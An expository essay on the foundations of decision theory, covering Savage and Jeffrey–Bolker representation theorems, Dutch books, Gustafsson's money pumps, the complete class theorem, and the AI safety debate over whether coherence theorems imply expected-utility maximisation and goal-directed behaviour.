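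### How many acts?

Savage compares outcomes using constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. An agent prefers outcome $X$ to outcome $Y$ if it prefers "$X$ whatever happens" to "$Y$ whatever happens". Savage then requires this ranking to stay the same when the agent learns which event has occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this axiom state neutrality.

Savage considers an apparent counterexample to state neutrality. Someone on their way to a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. They prefer the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if they learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. If owning a bathing suit is an outcome, state neutrality fails. Savage replies that owning one isn't an outcome in his sense. Outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach fiddling with a new racket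 while everybody else swims.

A drawback of this reply is that the agent must rank many acts that are not on offer. Suppose the picnic is at a beach, at some tennis courts or in the woods, and the shop sells bathing suits, rackets, kites and novels. If we treat the four items as outcomes, an act assigns one of them to each of the three places, so there are $4^3 = 64$ acts. Savage's theory requires the agent to rank all of them, which means 2,016 pairwise comparisons. The shop offers only the four constant acts, because a racket is still a racket wherever the picnic is. One of the other 60 is a sealed parcel that contains a bathing suit if the picnic is at the beach, a racket if it is at the courts and a novel if it is in the woods. These acts are odd, but a friend who knew the location could arrange any of them.

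Savage recommends describing the outcomes so that each one includes the place. There are then twelve outcomes, such as "having a bathing suit at the beach" and "having a racket in the woods", and so $12^3 = 1{,}728$ acts. Only the original 64 make sense. One of the other 1,664, for example, gives the agent a bathing suit at the beach if the picnic is in the woods. All twelve constant acts are contradictory in this way, and Savage uses these acts to define preferences between outcomes.

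The philosopher John Broome calls the requirement to rank every function from states to outcomes the rectangular field assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between this assumption and state neutrality. State neutrality is plausible only if outcomes are very detailed, but more detail makes the rectangular field assumption less plausible. We can reconcile the sure-thing principle with the Allais choices by treating "nothing, after turning down a certain fortune" as a separate outcome, but then the agent must also rank acts that lead to this outcome when there was no fortune to turn down.

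Savage's own theorem requires the agent to rank infinitely many acts rather than 64, because his last axiom needs infinitely many states. He also treats a chain of decisions as a single choice of policy, which in the extreme would mean choosing a detailed plan for one's whole life now. He calls this "utterly ridiculous" and says that nobody could even plan a picnic that way. In practice, people isolate a "small world" of a few states and acts, but Savage could not say how they should select it.

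According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some philosophers, including James Joyce, consider the contradictory acts the main problem with Savage's result, while James Dreier has argued that they aren't so important. Savage's proof also assumes more of them than it needs. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, obtain essentially the same result with only two constant acts. Two are enough to measure beliefs because a bet needs only a prize and something worse. Richard Bradley has dropped the rectangular field assumption by adding other structure to the set of options. So the theory can probably do without most of the absurd acts, but the agent must still rank far more acts than it could ever choose between.

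### The same preferences with different probabilities

In the egg bet, we assumed that a dollar is worth the same to the person whichever egg is good. If the value of a prize varies with the state, preferences no longer determine probabilities.

Suppose someone would rather have a lemonade voucher that is valid only if tomorrow is hot than one that is valid only if tomorrow is cold. They might think tomorrow will probably be hot, or they might think hot and cold weather are equally likely but enjoy lemonade more in the heat. The table shows three sets of beliefs and desires. In all three, going without lemonade is worth 0 whatever the weather.

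| Probability of hot | Value of lemonade if hot | Value of lemonade if cold | Hot-weather voucher | Cold-weather voucher | Both vouchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3/4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1/4 | 12 | 4/3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The expected utilities in the last three columns are the same in every row, so nothing the person chooses among these options can tell us which row is right. Someone who thinks hot weather is unlikely makes the same choices as someone who expects it. The trick works for any number of states. Replace the probabilities $P(s)$ with any others, $Q(s)$, that are zero only where $P(s)$ is zero, and multiply the utilities in each state by $P(s)/Q(s)$. Then

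$$Q(s) \times \frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,u(x,s) = P(s)\,u(x,s)$$

and every act keeps its expected utility.

State neutrality doesn't rule out any of the rows. It only requires lemonade to be better than no lemonade in both kinds of weather, which is true in every row. Savage gets a unique probability because his formula uses a utility function $u(x)$ that depends on the outcome but not the state, and only the top row has this form. His theorem therefore finds the one probability function that fits the agent's preferences *if* each outcome is equally valuable in every state. An interpreter who wants to know what the agent believes has to establish this assumption some other way.

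If we treated "lemonade on a hot day" and "lemonade on a cold day" as different outcomes, an act that delivered "lemonade on a hot day" in cold weather would distinguish the top two rows. No experimenter can offer this act, because it is one of the contradictory ones. It would be worth $1/4 \times 4 = 1$ in the top row, less than the hot-weather voucher, and $1/2 \times 6 = 3$ in the middle row, the same as the voucher. It is more practical to look for a prize whose value doesn't depend on the state, as Savage does by promising to replace the eggs. But to know that we have found one, we already need to know something about what the person wants.

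### Jeffrey's propositions

Savage's theory also assumes that the agent's act doesn't affect which state is actual. Suppose a smoker who enjoys smoking is deciding whether to quit. The natural states are "I will have a long life" and "I will have a short life". Let a long life be worth 10 and a short one 0, and let smoking add 1 to either. Smoking is then better in both states, so by the sure-thing principle the smoker should keep smoking. This reasoning is bad because smoking makes a short life more likely.

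Savage would have to describe the states differently, for instance by how the smoker's body would respond to smoking and to quitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a suitable description may always exist, but points out that we can find it only if we know which states the agent considers independent of her acts. That is information about her beliefs, which the theorem was supposed to derive from her preferences.

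Jeffrey avoids the problem by having only one kind of thing for the agent to think about. Beliefs, desires and preferences all apply to propositions, which we can think of as sets of possible worlds. "It will rain" is a proposition, and so is "I will quit smoking". An act is just a proposition that the agent can make true. If $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are mutually exclusive ways for $p$ to be true, and together cover all of them, the desirability of $p$ is

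$$V(p) = \sum_i V(p_i)\,P(p_i \mid p)$$

The probabilities are conditional on $p$, so they can depend on the act. If the smoker has a 50% chance of a long life if she smokes and an 80% chance if she quits, then

$$V(\text{smoke}) = 0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times 1 = 6$$
$$V(\text{quit}) = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$$

and quitting is better.

For two propositions $A$ and $B$ that can't both be true, the formula becomes

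$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.3 to the picnic being at the beach and 0.2 to it being at the tennis courts. If the beach has a desirability of 4 and the courts 0, "the beach or the courts" has a desirability of $(0.3 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 0)/0.5 = 2.4$. This is closer to 4 than to 0 because the beach is the more likely of the two.

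The product $P(A)V(A)$ is a signed measure, which means it adds up over incompatible propositions as probability does but can be negative. If we write it as $\mu(A)$, then $V(A) = \mu(A)/P(A)$. Desirability is therefore like density, which is mass divided by volume. When we put two objects together, their masses and volumes add, and the density of the whole is between the densities of the parts.

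Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. The agent's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must also satisfy two conditions, averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires that if $A$ and $B$ are incompatible and the agent prefers $A$ to $B$, then "$A$ or $B$" ranks strictly between them. If $A$ and $B$ tie, "$A$ or $B$" ties with both. Averaging is weaker than the sure-thing principle, and the Allais choices don't directly violate it.

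Impartiality lets the theory compare probabilities without bets. Imagine a child who will get exactly one birthday present. A kite and a novel would be equally good, with a desirability of 5, and a bicycle would be better, with a desirability of 10. The child thinks the kite has a probability of 0.2, the novel 0.4 and the bicycle 0.1. Then

$$V(\text{kite or bicycle}) = \frac{0.2 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 10}{0.3} \approx 6.7$$
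$$V(\text{novel or bicycle}) = \frac{0.4 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 10}{0.5} = 6$$

"Kite or bicycle" is better news because the kite is less likely than the novel, which leaves a bigger share of the probability for the bicycle. If the child were indifferent between the two pieces of news, that would show that the kite and the novel were equally likely. Impartiality requires that the child then remain indifferent if we replace the bicycle with any other present that isn't exactly as good as the kite and the novel. The condition is hard to find compelling unless one already has probabilities in mind, and Jeffrey acknowledged this when he wrote, "The axiom is there because we need it".

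### Beliefs that preferences leave open

Savage's theorem gives the agent one probability function, but Bolker's generally allows many. The table below shows the original probabilities and desirabilities on the left and an alternative pair on the right.

| Where the picnic is | Probability | Desirability | Alternative probability | Alternative desirability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beach | 0.3 | 4 | 0.6 | 2 |
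| Beach or courts | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Courts | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Beach or woods | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Courts or woods | 0.7 | −1.7 | 0.4 | −3 |
| Woods | 0.5 | −2.4 | 0.2 | −6 |

Both pairs obey the averaging formula and rank the propositions in the same order. But in the left pair the woods are more likely than the beach, and in the right pair the beach is three times as likely as the woods. So the agent's preferences don't even determine which place she considers more likely.

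The alternative numbers come from

$$P'(A) = P(A)\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{4}V(A)\Big), \qquad V'(A) = \frac{V(A)}{1 + \tfrac{1}{4}V(A)}$$

The product of probability and desirability doesn't change, and $V'$ always rises when $V$ rises. The new probabilities add to 1 because the average desirability over all three places is zero. The formulas work as long as every proposition has a desirability above −4, since otherwise some probabilities would be zero or negative. If desirability had neither an upper nor a lower limit, every change of this type would give some proposition a zero or negative probability, which is why Bolker's theorem does give unique probabilities in that case.

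Even bounded preferences fix some of an agent's beliefs. Changing the representation multiplies the probabilities of two equally desirable propositions by the same number, so their order of likelihood is the same in every representation. This is why the kite and the novel had to be equally good.

Economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that one of the main reasons may be that preferences don't determine beliefs in it. This is unwelcome if preferences are the only attitudes that behaviour reveals. Joyce thinks the theory is right about this, and that Savage gets unique probabilities only by imposing conditions that are too strong. The lemonade voucher example supports Joyce, since Savage's probabilities were unique there only because his formula excluded the alternatives. Anyone who wants unique probabilities in Jeffrey's theory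 can add axioms about which propositions the agent considers more likely, as Joyce suggests, or extend the options to include "if … then" propositions, as Bradley does.

### Richness and austerity

A recent defence of the Jeffrey–Bolker framework starts from the fact that an agent is part of the world it is thinking about. The position, called subjective naturalism, requires a theory of decision to cover every proposition the agent can entertain, including those about its own acts and beliefs (richness), and to leave out anything the agent regards as impossible (austerity).

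Savage's framework meets neither requirement. He assigns probabilities to states and treats acts as functions on those states, so "I will take an umbrella" has no probability. The rectangular field assumption also requires the agent to have a very large set of preferences. If nuclear war and an alien invasion are among the outcomes, the agent has to rank an act that brings about a nuclear war if it rains and an alien invasion if it doesn't. In Jeffrey's theory, "I will take an umbrella" and "by noon I will be nearly certain of rain" are propositions like any other, and the preference ranking leaves out propositions with zero probability.

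The case for richness is clearest when people doubt their own future behaviour. Someone considering a gym membership needs to know how likely they are to use it. If choosing a membership means choosing a whole policy, as Savage proposes, the policy already specifies when they will go, and they can't be unsure whether they will follow it. We could treat their future behaviour as part of the state, but then the same visit to the gym would be part of the state on Monday and an act on Tuesday.

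Probabilities for the choice an agent is currently making are more controversial. Isaac Levi argued that the agent can't sensibly assign them, and Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that they are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry, that in Jeffrey's theory the agent seems to assess her own options from a third-person perspective, though subjective naturalists might well see that as an advantage.

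Austerity causes more difficulty with counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose you choose between two rooms, one of which contains $100, and then see that the money was in the other one. You are now certain which room you entered, so "I entered the other room" has zero probability and the theory no longer covers it. A defender of austerity can say that "I should have picked the other room" is a lesson for similar choices in the future. This works if there will be similar choices, but it works less well for counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it had landed heads, the predictor would have paid you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Once you have seen tails, the only reason to pay comes from a case you know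 didn't happen.

Philosophers have also long disputed whether an agent should choose the act with the highest desirability. In a variant of the smoker example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a taste for smoking and an early death. The conditional probabilities could be the same as before, so quitting would still score 8 to smoking's 6, even though it wouldn't make the smoker live longer and would only be evidence that she lacks the gene. Causal decision theorists conclude that she should use the probabilities of what her act would bring about. Joyce and Bradley have both developed causal theories within Jeffrey's framework, so one can accept that agents rank propositions but deny that they should choose by desirability. But a causal theory needs some account of what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, which a strict version of austerity may not allow.

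The theorem is also limited by its assumption that Bolker's algebra of propositions is atomless, meaning that the agent can always divide a proposition into more specific ones, for example by adding the result of another coin toss. A computer with a finite memory can represent only a finite number of propositions, so it doesn't meet this condition. The averaging formula still works for three picnic sites, but Bolker's proof that preferences lead to it doesn't apply. Zoltan Domotor published a finite version of the theory in 1978, according to a survey by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn.

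The preferences also have to be complete, even over pairs of propositions as unrelated as "it will rain in Lima" and "I will learn Welsh".

Jeffrey–Bolker theory still starts with preferences. It lets the agent's picture of the world include the agent, but doesn't explain what makes a brain or a program prefer one proposition to another. The mathematics also doesn't show that preferences are more basic than beliefs and desires, since we could equally begin with a probability function and a desirability function that obey the averaging formula and derive the preferences from them.

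### Ranking programs

Savage and Jeffrey both assume that we know how the agent divides the world. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) argue that most decisions don't come with a list of states and outcomes. An investor chooses between actions such as "buy IBM" and "do nothing", and an economist then decides what the states are. In their theory, the options are short programs made from a finite set of actions and a finite set of tests. A test is a statement about the world, such as "the economy will be strong next year". If $a$ and $b$ are programs and $t$ is a test, then "if $t$ then $a$ else $b$" is also a program.

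The main axiom, cancellation, compares two lists of programs that lead to the same actions the same number of times, whatever the results of the tests. For example, the first list could contain $a$ and $b$, and the second "if $t$ then $a$ else $b$" and "if $t$ then $b$ else $a$". Whether or not $t$ is true, each list leads to $a$ once and $b$ once. So if the agent likes $a$ at least as much as "if $t$ then $a$ else $b$", it must like "if $t$ then $b$ else $a$" at least as much as $b$. Otherwise it would consider the first list better overall, even though both always lead to the same actions.

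Blume and colleagues prove that if an agent's preferences satisfy cancellation, we can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities so that the agent ranks programs by their expected utility. When preferences are complete, the states are the combinations of test results that the agent considers possible, so $n$ tests give at most $2^n$ states. A stronger form of cancellation covers incomplete preferences, which require a set of probability or utility functions instead of a single pair.

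Because the states are the agent's own, they can reflect the agent's misunderstandings. In a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. 18% preferred radiation when the researchers described how many patients survived, compared with 44% when they described the same results by how many died. An ordinary Savage model treats the two descriptions as the same event. In a model made from programs, "68 of 100 patients are alive after a year" and "32 of 100 patients have died within a year" are separate tests, and an agent that hasn't noticed they are equivalent can have states in which one is true and the other false.

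This flexibility makes the probabilities and utilities less informative. With two actions and one test there are only four distinct programs, and an agent might rank them like this:

$$a \;\succ\; \text{if } t \text{ then } a \text{ else } b \;\succ\; \text{if } t \text{ then } b \text{ else } a \;\succ\; b$$

We can represent this ranking with any probability of $t$ above 1/2 and any utilities that are higher for $a$ than for $b$. Savage avoids such loose constraints on probabilities and utilities by requiring preferences over a vast number of acts.

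The freedom to choose outcomes is a bigger concern. In their proof, Blume and colleagues first let the value of an action depend on the state, as lemonade's did, then redefine the outcomes so that the dependence disappears. They acknowledge that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside the theory justifies those outcomes. They also cite Grabiszewski's result that if preferences in a finite Savage problem are complete and transitive and satisfy a simple monotonicity condition, they maximise expected utility in some larger Savage problem that contains the original. So if we can choose the states and outcomes after seeing the preferences, the claim that an agent maximises expected utility rules out very little.

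Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, bring the actions into the language as well. Their basic action is "make $\varphi$ true", where $\varphi$ is a statement such as "the minimum wage is $15". The statement doesn't specify what else would happen, and businesses might close or employers might automate jobs. The agent therefore takes the outcome to be the "closest" state in which $\varphi$ is true, an idea that philosophers use to interpret counterfactuals. Bjorndahl and Halpern derive which state is closest from the agent's preferences, so their theorem produces the agent's probabilities, utilities and views about what each action would lead to. The theorem assumes that the agent can compare every pair of programs.

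## What Dutch books, money pumps and the complete class theorem show

The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Jeffrey–Bolker theorems apply to agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, but they don't give an agent a reason to satisfy those axioms. Philosophers and AI researchers have looked for that reason in Dutch books, money pumps and the complete class theorem. Each is meant to show that an agent that breaks some rule ends up with less than it could have had.

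### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, credits the Dutch book argument to Ramsey. The argument starts with an agent's credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and a rule that connects them to bets. If an agent's credence in rain is 0.6, $0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the agent will buy or sell the ticket at that price.

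Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it won't. A bookmaker sells them a ticket on each.

| Bet | Gain if it rains | Gain if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket on rain, bought for $0.60 | $0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Ticket on no rain, bought for $0.60 | −$0.60 | $0.40 |
| Both tickets | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The two tickets cost $1.20 in total, and exactly one of them will pay $1. If both credences were 0.3, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from this person for a total of $0.60 and collect $1, so the person would lose $0.40. The person avoids a sure loss only if the two credences add up to 1.

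Violating other laws of probability can also lead to a sure loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 that Ann will win a race, 0.3 that Ben will, and 0.6 that one of them will. They will buy a ticket on "Ann or Ben" for $0.60 and sell separate tickets on Ann and Ben for a total of $0.50. The payouts always cancel, so they lose $0.10. This couldn't happen if their credences obeyed the laws of probability. Each bet at a fair price would then have an expected gain of zero by their own credences, and so would any set of such bets, but a set that loses in every case has a negative expected gain.

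There is also a Dutch book against agents who violate conditionalisation, the rule that when you learn something, your new credence in rain should equal your old credence in rain *given* what you learned. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance of a cloudy morning and a 60% chance of rain if it is cloudy, but will think rain is only 50% likely once they see the clouds. Tonight, a bookmaker sells the agent a $1 ticket on rain for $0.60, with a refund if the morning is clear. If the morning is cloudy, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for $0.50. The agent loses $0.10 if it is cloudy and nothing if it is clear. The bookmaker then adds an even-odds bet that pays the agent $0.05 if it is cloudy and costs them $0.05 if it is clear. Now the agent loses $0.05 either way. This works only if the bookmaker knows in advance how the agent will react to clouds.

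Both arguments assume that the agent takes the bets one at a time. If the bookmaker offered both rain tickets together for $1.20, an agent with any credences could see that the pair will pay exactly $1 and refuse it. The Dutch book argument assumes that if each ticket is worth $0.60 to someone, the pair is worth $1.20 to them.

A defender can reply that refusing the pair reveals an inconsistency, because this person would pay $1.20 for a guaranteed dollar sold as two separate tickets but not as a package. On this interpretation, the inconsistency would exist even if nobody ever took a bet, and the bookmaker only makes it visible. This is close to Ramsey's view of probability as a condition of consistency. However, it gives up the claim that the agent will lose money, which someone predicting the agent's behaviour would need.

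Dutch book arguments also restrict only credences. An agent whose credences obey the probability axioms can still make the Allais choices or have cyclic preferences among three holidays. Money pump arguments are meant to rule out preferences like these.

### Money pumps and foresight

Gustafsson opens his book with an example from 1955. A university has three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. A candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank matters more than $500, but prefers C to A because $1,000 is too much to give up.

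The candidate starts with contract A. Suppose the dean charges $1 for each swap, instead of the $20 in Gustafsson's example. The candidate pays to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the same contract and $3 less.

Gustafsson doesn't find this version convincing, because the candidate seems not to know what is coming, and losing to someone who knows more than you do isn't a sign of irrationality. A candidate who knows about all three offers can reason backwards from the last one. They would accept the third offer, since they prefer A to B even after paying. So if they accepted the second offer, they would end up with A, $3 poorer. They would rather keep C, so they would refuse it. They therefore accept only the first offer, because they prefer getting C for $1 to keeping A.

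A different series of offers, which Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, works against candidates who plan ahead. The candidate again starts with A and knows all the offers in advance.

| Offer | If the candidate accepts | If the candidate refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | pays $1, keeps A, and gets no more offers | the dean makes offer 2 |
| 2 | swaps A for B, and gets no more offers | the dean makes offer 3 |
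| 3 | swaps A for C | keeps A and pays nothing |

At offer 3, the candidate would take C. Refusing offer 2 therefore means getting C, and they prefer B, so they would accept offer 2. Refusing offer 1 then means getting B. They would rather pay $1 and have A, so they pay, even though they could have kept A for free by refusing every offer. If small changes in wealth don't affect the candidate's preferences, a longer series of offers can make them pay more than $1,000,000.

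The Upfront Money Pump has the advantage of ending at the first choice. The agent only has to trust its future self to choose sensibly at points it could reach by choosing rationally. In some other pumps, the agent has to keep that trust even after making several foolish choices in a row.

The argument still has several premises. The candidate must be willing to pay some small amount to get an option they prefer. It must be irrational to pay knowingly for something you could keep for free. Each choice must depend only on the options still available, a premise Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. He also assumes that rationality isn't a matter of luck, so preferences that would force you to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone will ever meet such a dean, and Gustafsson says he isn't trying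 to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.

The usual way to resist the argument is to make a plan and stick to it. A resolute candidate refuses all three offers and keeps both A and the dollar. Gustafsson objects that at offer 3 the candidate prefers C, so keeping to the plan means choosing against their preference. They could change their preferences to match the plan, but that would concede that the original preferences were the problem. If they say they now care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, Gustafsson replies that their reasons for making it no longer apply.

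If rationality means choosing well at each moment, these replies are fairly persuasive. They are less useful for predicting what an agent will do, because a person or program that sticks to its plans will keep the dollar even if a philosopher considers it irrational.

Economists use money pumps to measure how inconsistent real people are. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) studies an index of the share of a shopper's spending that someone could extract by exploiting cycles in what they buy. In one example, a shopper spends $11 on a basket of goods when a second basket would have cost $8. On another trip, at different prices, the shopper spends $9 on the second basket when the first would have cost $7. If the shopper had bought each basket on the other trip, the two would have cost $15 in total instead of $20. The $5 difference is 25% of what the shopper spent, so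 the index is 25%.

Kader applies the method to supermarket records and finds such cycles in the purchases of 396 households. Nobody collected this money. The calculation also assumes that the shopper's tastes stay the same between trips, but someone who hosts a dinner one week and diets the next could buy the same two baskets without being inconsistent.

### Pumps for the other axioms

The Upfront Money Pump rules out only cycles of strict preference. To derive expected utility, Gustafsson needs all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. He uses a separate money pump to argue for completeness, and his arguments for the other three axioms assume it.

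Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C. These preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preference. Gustafsson gets a strict cycle by introducing A⁻, which is A minus a small fee. If the fee is small enough, the agent still prefers A⁻ to B. Since it is indifferent between A and C, it should also prefer C to A⁻. It then prefers A⁻ to B, B to C, and C to A⁻, so the Upfront Money Pump works.

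This assumes that a small fee always breaks a tie, which is a special case of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remain indifferent if the Boston trip costs $1. Gustafsson replies that indifference that persists despite small fees causes the same problem as a preferential gap, and that a variation of his money pump for completeness works against it.

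He also has an argument that doesn't rely on ties. Suppose that exactly one of three events will happen, and consider three gambles:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

The first gamble is better than the second in events 1 and 2 and ties with it in event 3, so the agent should prefer the first. By the same reasoning, the agent should prefer the second gamble to the third and the third to the first, which makes a cycle. But if the three events are equally likely, all three gambles give A, B and C a 1/3 chance each. An agent that cares only about the probabilities of outcomes would consider the gambles the same option, so it would reject the rule of always preferring a gamble that is better in some events and worse in none.

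For independence, suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but also prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, a pattern known as the common-ratio effect. They hold a ticket with a 1/3 chance of $3 million from a two-stage draw, with a 2/3 chance of reaching the second stage and then a 1/2 chance of winning. An exploiter offers to go away for a small fee. If they refuse and reach the second stage, the exploiter will offer them $1 million for the ticket.

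They know that they would accept, so refusing to pay the fee would give them a 2/3 chance of $1 million. They prefer their 1/3 chance of $3 million, even after paying the fee, so they pay to stop their future self from selling the ticket. They could have kept it for free by refusing both offers.

This argument doesn't assume completeness or transitivity, but it only shows that mixing two options with a third can't *reverse* a strict preference. Expected utility also requires that mixing can't turn a strict preference into a tie. To rule that out, Gustafsson assumes completeness, transitivity, and a principle that making one prize in a lottery worse makes the whole lottery worse.

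Continuity is the hardest axiom to defend with a money pump. Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers two candy bars to one, but wouldn't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. Suppose they have a lottery that almost certainly gives them two bars but has a tiny chance of killing them. They will pay the same fee to remove that chance whether it is one in a million or one in a trillion.

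This isn't strictly a money pump, because they get something for the fee. Gustafsson calls it "almost" a money-pump argument. It needs the extra premise that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability, and he grants that this may be less plausible than his other premises. Someone who gives absolute priority to staying alive would reject this premise and have no reason to regret the fee.

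### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem compares policies, and involves no trades or exploiter. A policy specifies an action for each possible observation. Suppose a gardener has three policies for responding to the weather forecast, and we know each policy's average loss if the night is frosty and if it is mild.

| Policy | Loss if frosty | Loss if mild |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 4 |
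| b | 4 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 3 |
| Coin flip between a and b | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Flipping a coin between a and b gives a lower expected loss than c on both kinds of night, so the coin flip dominates c. Neither a nor b alone dominates c, because each is worse than c on one kind of night.

There is also no probability of frost that would make c the best policy. If $p$ is the probability of frost, the expected losses are

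$$a:\; p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 3p, \qquad b:\; 4p + (1-p) = 1 + 3p, \qquad c:\; 3$$

For c to be at least as good as a, $p$ must be at most 1/3, and for c to be at least as good as b, $p$ must be at least 2/3. No value of $p$ meets both conditions.

If c had a loss of 2 on both kinds of night, the coin flip would no longer beat it, and c would be the best policy for any $p$ between 1/3 and 2/3. The complete class theorem generalises this result. In problems with finitely many states and policies, a policy is undominated exactly when it has the lowest expected loss for some set of probabilities that gives every state a probability above zero. Every state needs a probability above zero because an agent certain of frost would consider a policy with losses of 1 and 5 just as good as a, although a dominates it.

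The complete class theorem comes closest of the three results to what people want from a coherence theorem, since it directly connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility. But it takes the losses as given. Because losses are numbers, we can always compare two policies on a frosty night, so preferences within each state are already complete and transitive. By giving the coin flip a loss of 2.5, we also assume that the agent evaluates chances by averaging. An agent who dislikes leaving things to chance might prefer c to the coin flip.

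The theorem therefore starts with utilities and derives probabilities, but it doesn't show that the agent believes those probabilities. An agent that follows the improved version of c acts as if the probability of frost were somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3, but it might be following a rule of thumb that doesn't involve probabilities.

### Do coherence theorems exist?

*There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, reviews the results that AI safety writers have cited. None of them shows that agents we can't represent as maximising expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies, and the reason differs for each.

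| Cited result | What it says | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Jeffrey–Bolker theorems | preferences that satisfy the axioms have an expected utility representation | any mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | agents who violate the laws of probability or conditionalisation can lose money for certain | any restriction on preferences |
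| Cox's theorem | degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | preferences and dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | undominated policies maximise expected utility for some probabilities | an argument for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |
| Omohundro's 2007 argument | agents without vulnerabilities maximise expected utility | an argument for completeness and continuity, which it overlooks |

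An agent can avoid cyclic preferences without ranking all its options, because it may have a preferential gap between two of them. Omohundro's mistake about completeness is to overlook this possibility, which is easy to do. Thornley adds that Omohundro's argument for independence relies on an article by Green, who assumed all the other axioms and claimed only qualified support for independence.

Gustafsson's book appeared long after most of the claims that Thornley criticises. Thornley doesn't count the book's money-pump arguments as theorems either, because they depend on premises that a reasonable person could reject, such as decision-tree separability.

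Some readers replied that "coherence theorem" was always a looser term, covering any result that connects avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour with having some kind of consistency. One comment on *There are no coherence theorems* calls the post's title "just straightforwardly wrong". Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an explanatory article for people interested in AI alignment, uses the term roughly this way. One of its examples, from Omohundro, is a person who wastes money on taxis because of cyclic preferences among San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland. The article then suggests that if we can't view an agent's behaviour as fitting a consistent preference ordering, the agent must be using dominated strategies. It offers this as a "broadly speaking" summary of such theorems and acknowledges caveats.

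If people use the term "coherence theorem" loosely, the existence of such theorems doesn't establish that capable agents will maximise expected utility. The complete class theorem does give this conclusion if preferences are complete and transitive, so some defenders consider the gap harmless. But completeness and transitivity are two of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and they are part of what the argument was supposed to prove.

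I think Thornley is right about the theorems, but his essay goes too far when it suggests that without completeness the money pumps establish none of the other axioms. Gustafsson's arguments for the full versions of these axioms do assume completeness. But *Money-Pump Arguments* also gives arguments against preference cycles, and against reversing a preference by mixing, that don't assume it. If we accept their other premises, these arguments apply even to an agent with many preferential gaps. They rule out some kinds of incoherence but still allow agents that don't maximise expected utility.

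### When has the agent lost anything?

A money pump works only if the agent ends up with something worse by its own standards. In the dean's office example, we assumed that the candidate cared only about the contract and the money. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out that if we allow an agent to care about anything at all, any behaviour maximises some utility function.

The trick is to define utility over complete histories of the world instead of outcomes such as "contract A and $3 less". Take any agent, and let

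$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent acts throughout history } h \text{ as it in fact would} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent maximises $U$ whatever it does. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature gets the highest possible utility if its utility function gives 1 to histories in which it twitches exactly as it does. Likewise, the candidate who pays the dean $3 might have a utility function that favours histories in which they pay the dean $3.

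Shah uses this to argue that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument from two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that an agent can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as "technically sound", but suggests that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts also accepts that coherence is consistent with any observed behaviour.

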